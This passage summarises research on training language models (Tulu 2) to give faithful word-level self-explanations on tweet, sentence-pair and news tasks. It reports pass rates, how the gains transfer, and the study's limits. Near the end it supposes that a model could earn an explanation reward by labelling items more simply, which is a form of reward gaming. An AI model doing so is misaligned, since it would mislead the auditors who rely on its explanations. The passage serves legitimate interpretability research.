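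In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) looked more closely at whether the benefits carry over to new tasks and new kinds of explanation. They used two versions of Tulu 2, an older open model, and three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, classifying e-SNLI-style sentence pairs, and sorting news by topic. For each item, they hid each word in turn and found the one whose absence most reduced the probability of the model's label.

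They used this to build training explanations in three styles. The model had to name the word, black it out in the text, or replace it with a word that should change the label. An explanation passed if removing or replacing the word changed the model's label. For tweets, training the larger model on these explanations raised the pass rate from 14% to 26% for naming the word, from 11% to 20% for blacking it out, and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Training it on correct labels instead did not bring a similar improvement.

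The pass rate for naming a word is low partly because hiding even the most influential word changed the label in only 30% of the training examples the researchers checked. Many labels depend on several words, so a faithful one-word explanation often fails this test. Training didn't help everywhere, and for sentence pairs the larger model's pass rate for replacements fell from 24% to 19%.

Only training the model to name important words led to reliable gains on new tasks. A model trained this way on tweets improved by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news. Training in the other two explanation styles helped much less on new tasks. Gains transferred more consistently between styles. For example, a model trained only to name important words also got better at editing a text to change the label it had assigned.

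The models may have learned which words usually matter in a given task, such as "hate" in a tweet, without learning anything specific to themselves. Doi and colleagues found that the words in the explanations changed sensibly with the task, with "Iraq" and "Google" appearing for news topics, so the models weren't relying on a fixed list. But an outsider could make the same guesses, and the study didn't compare the models with an outside explainer or test whether the explanations help an observer predict a model's other labels.

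Training could reward a model when its explanations improve an observer's predictions of its labels. Mayne and colleagues regard this as a natural next step and cite Hase and Potts (2026) as progress towards it. One danger is that the model could also earn the reward by labelling items in a simpler way that is easier to describe.

Training can change a model's labels even when it targets only the explanations. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy overall, but after the larger model learned to name influential words in news items, its accuracy at classifying them fell from 82% to 60%. The trained model would then be explaining labels that the original model didn't give, so its explanations wouldn't help an auditor investigating past decisions.
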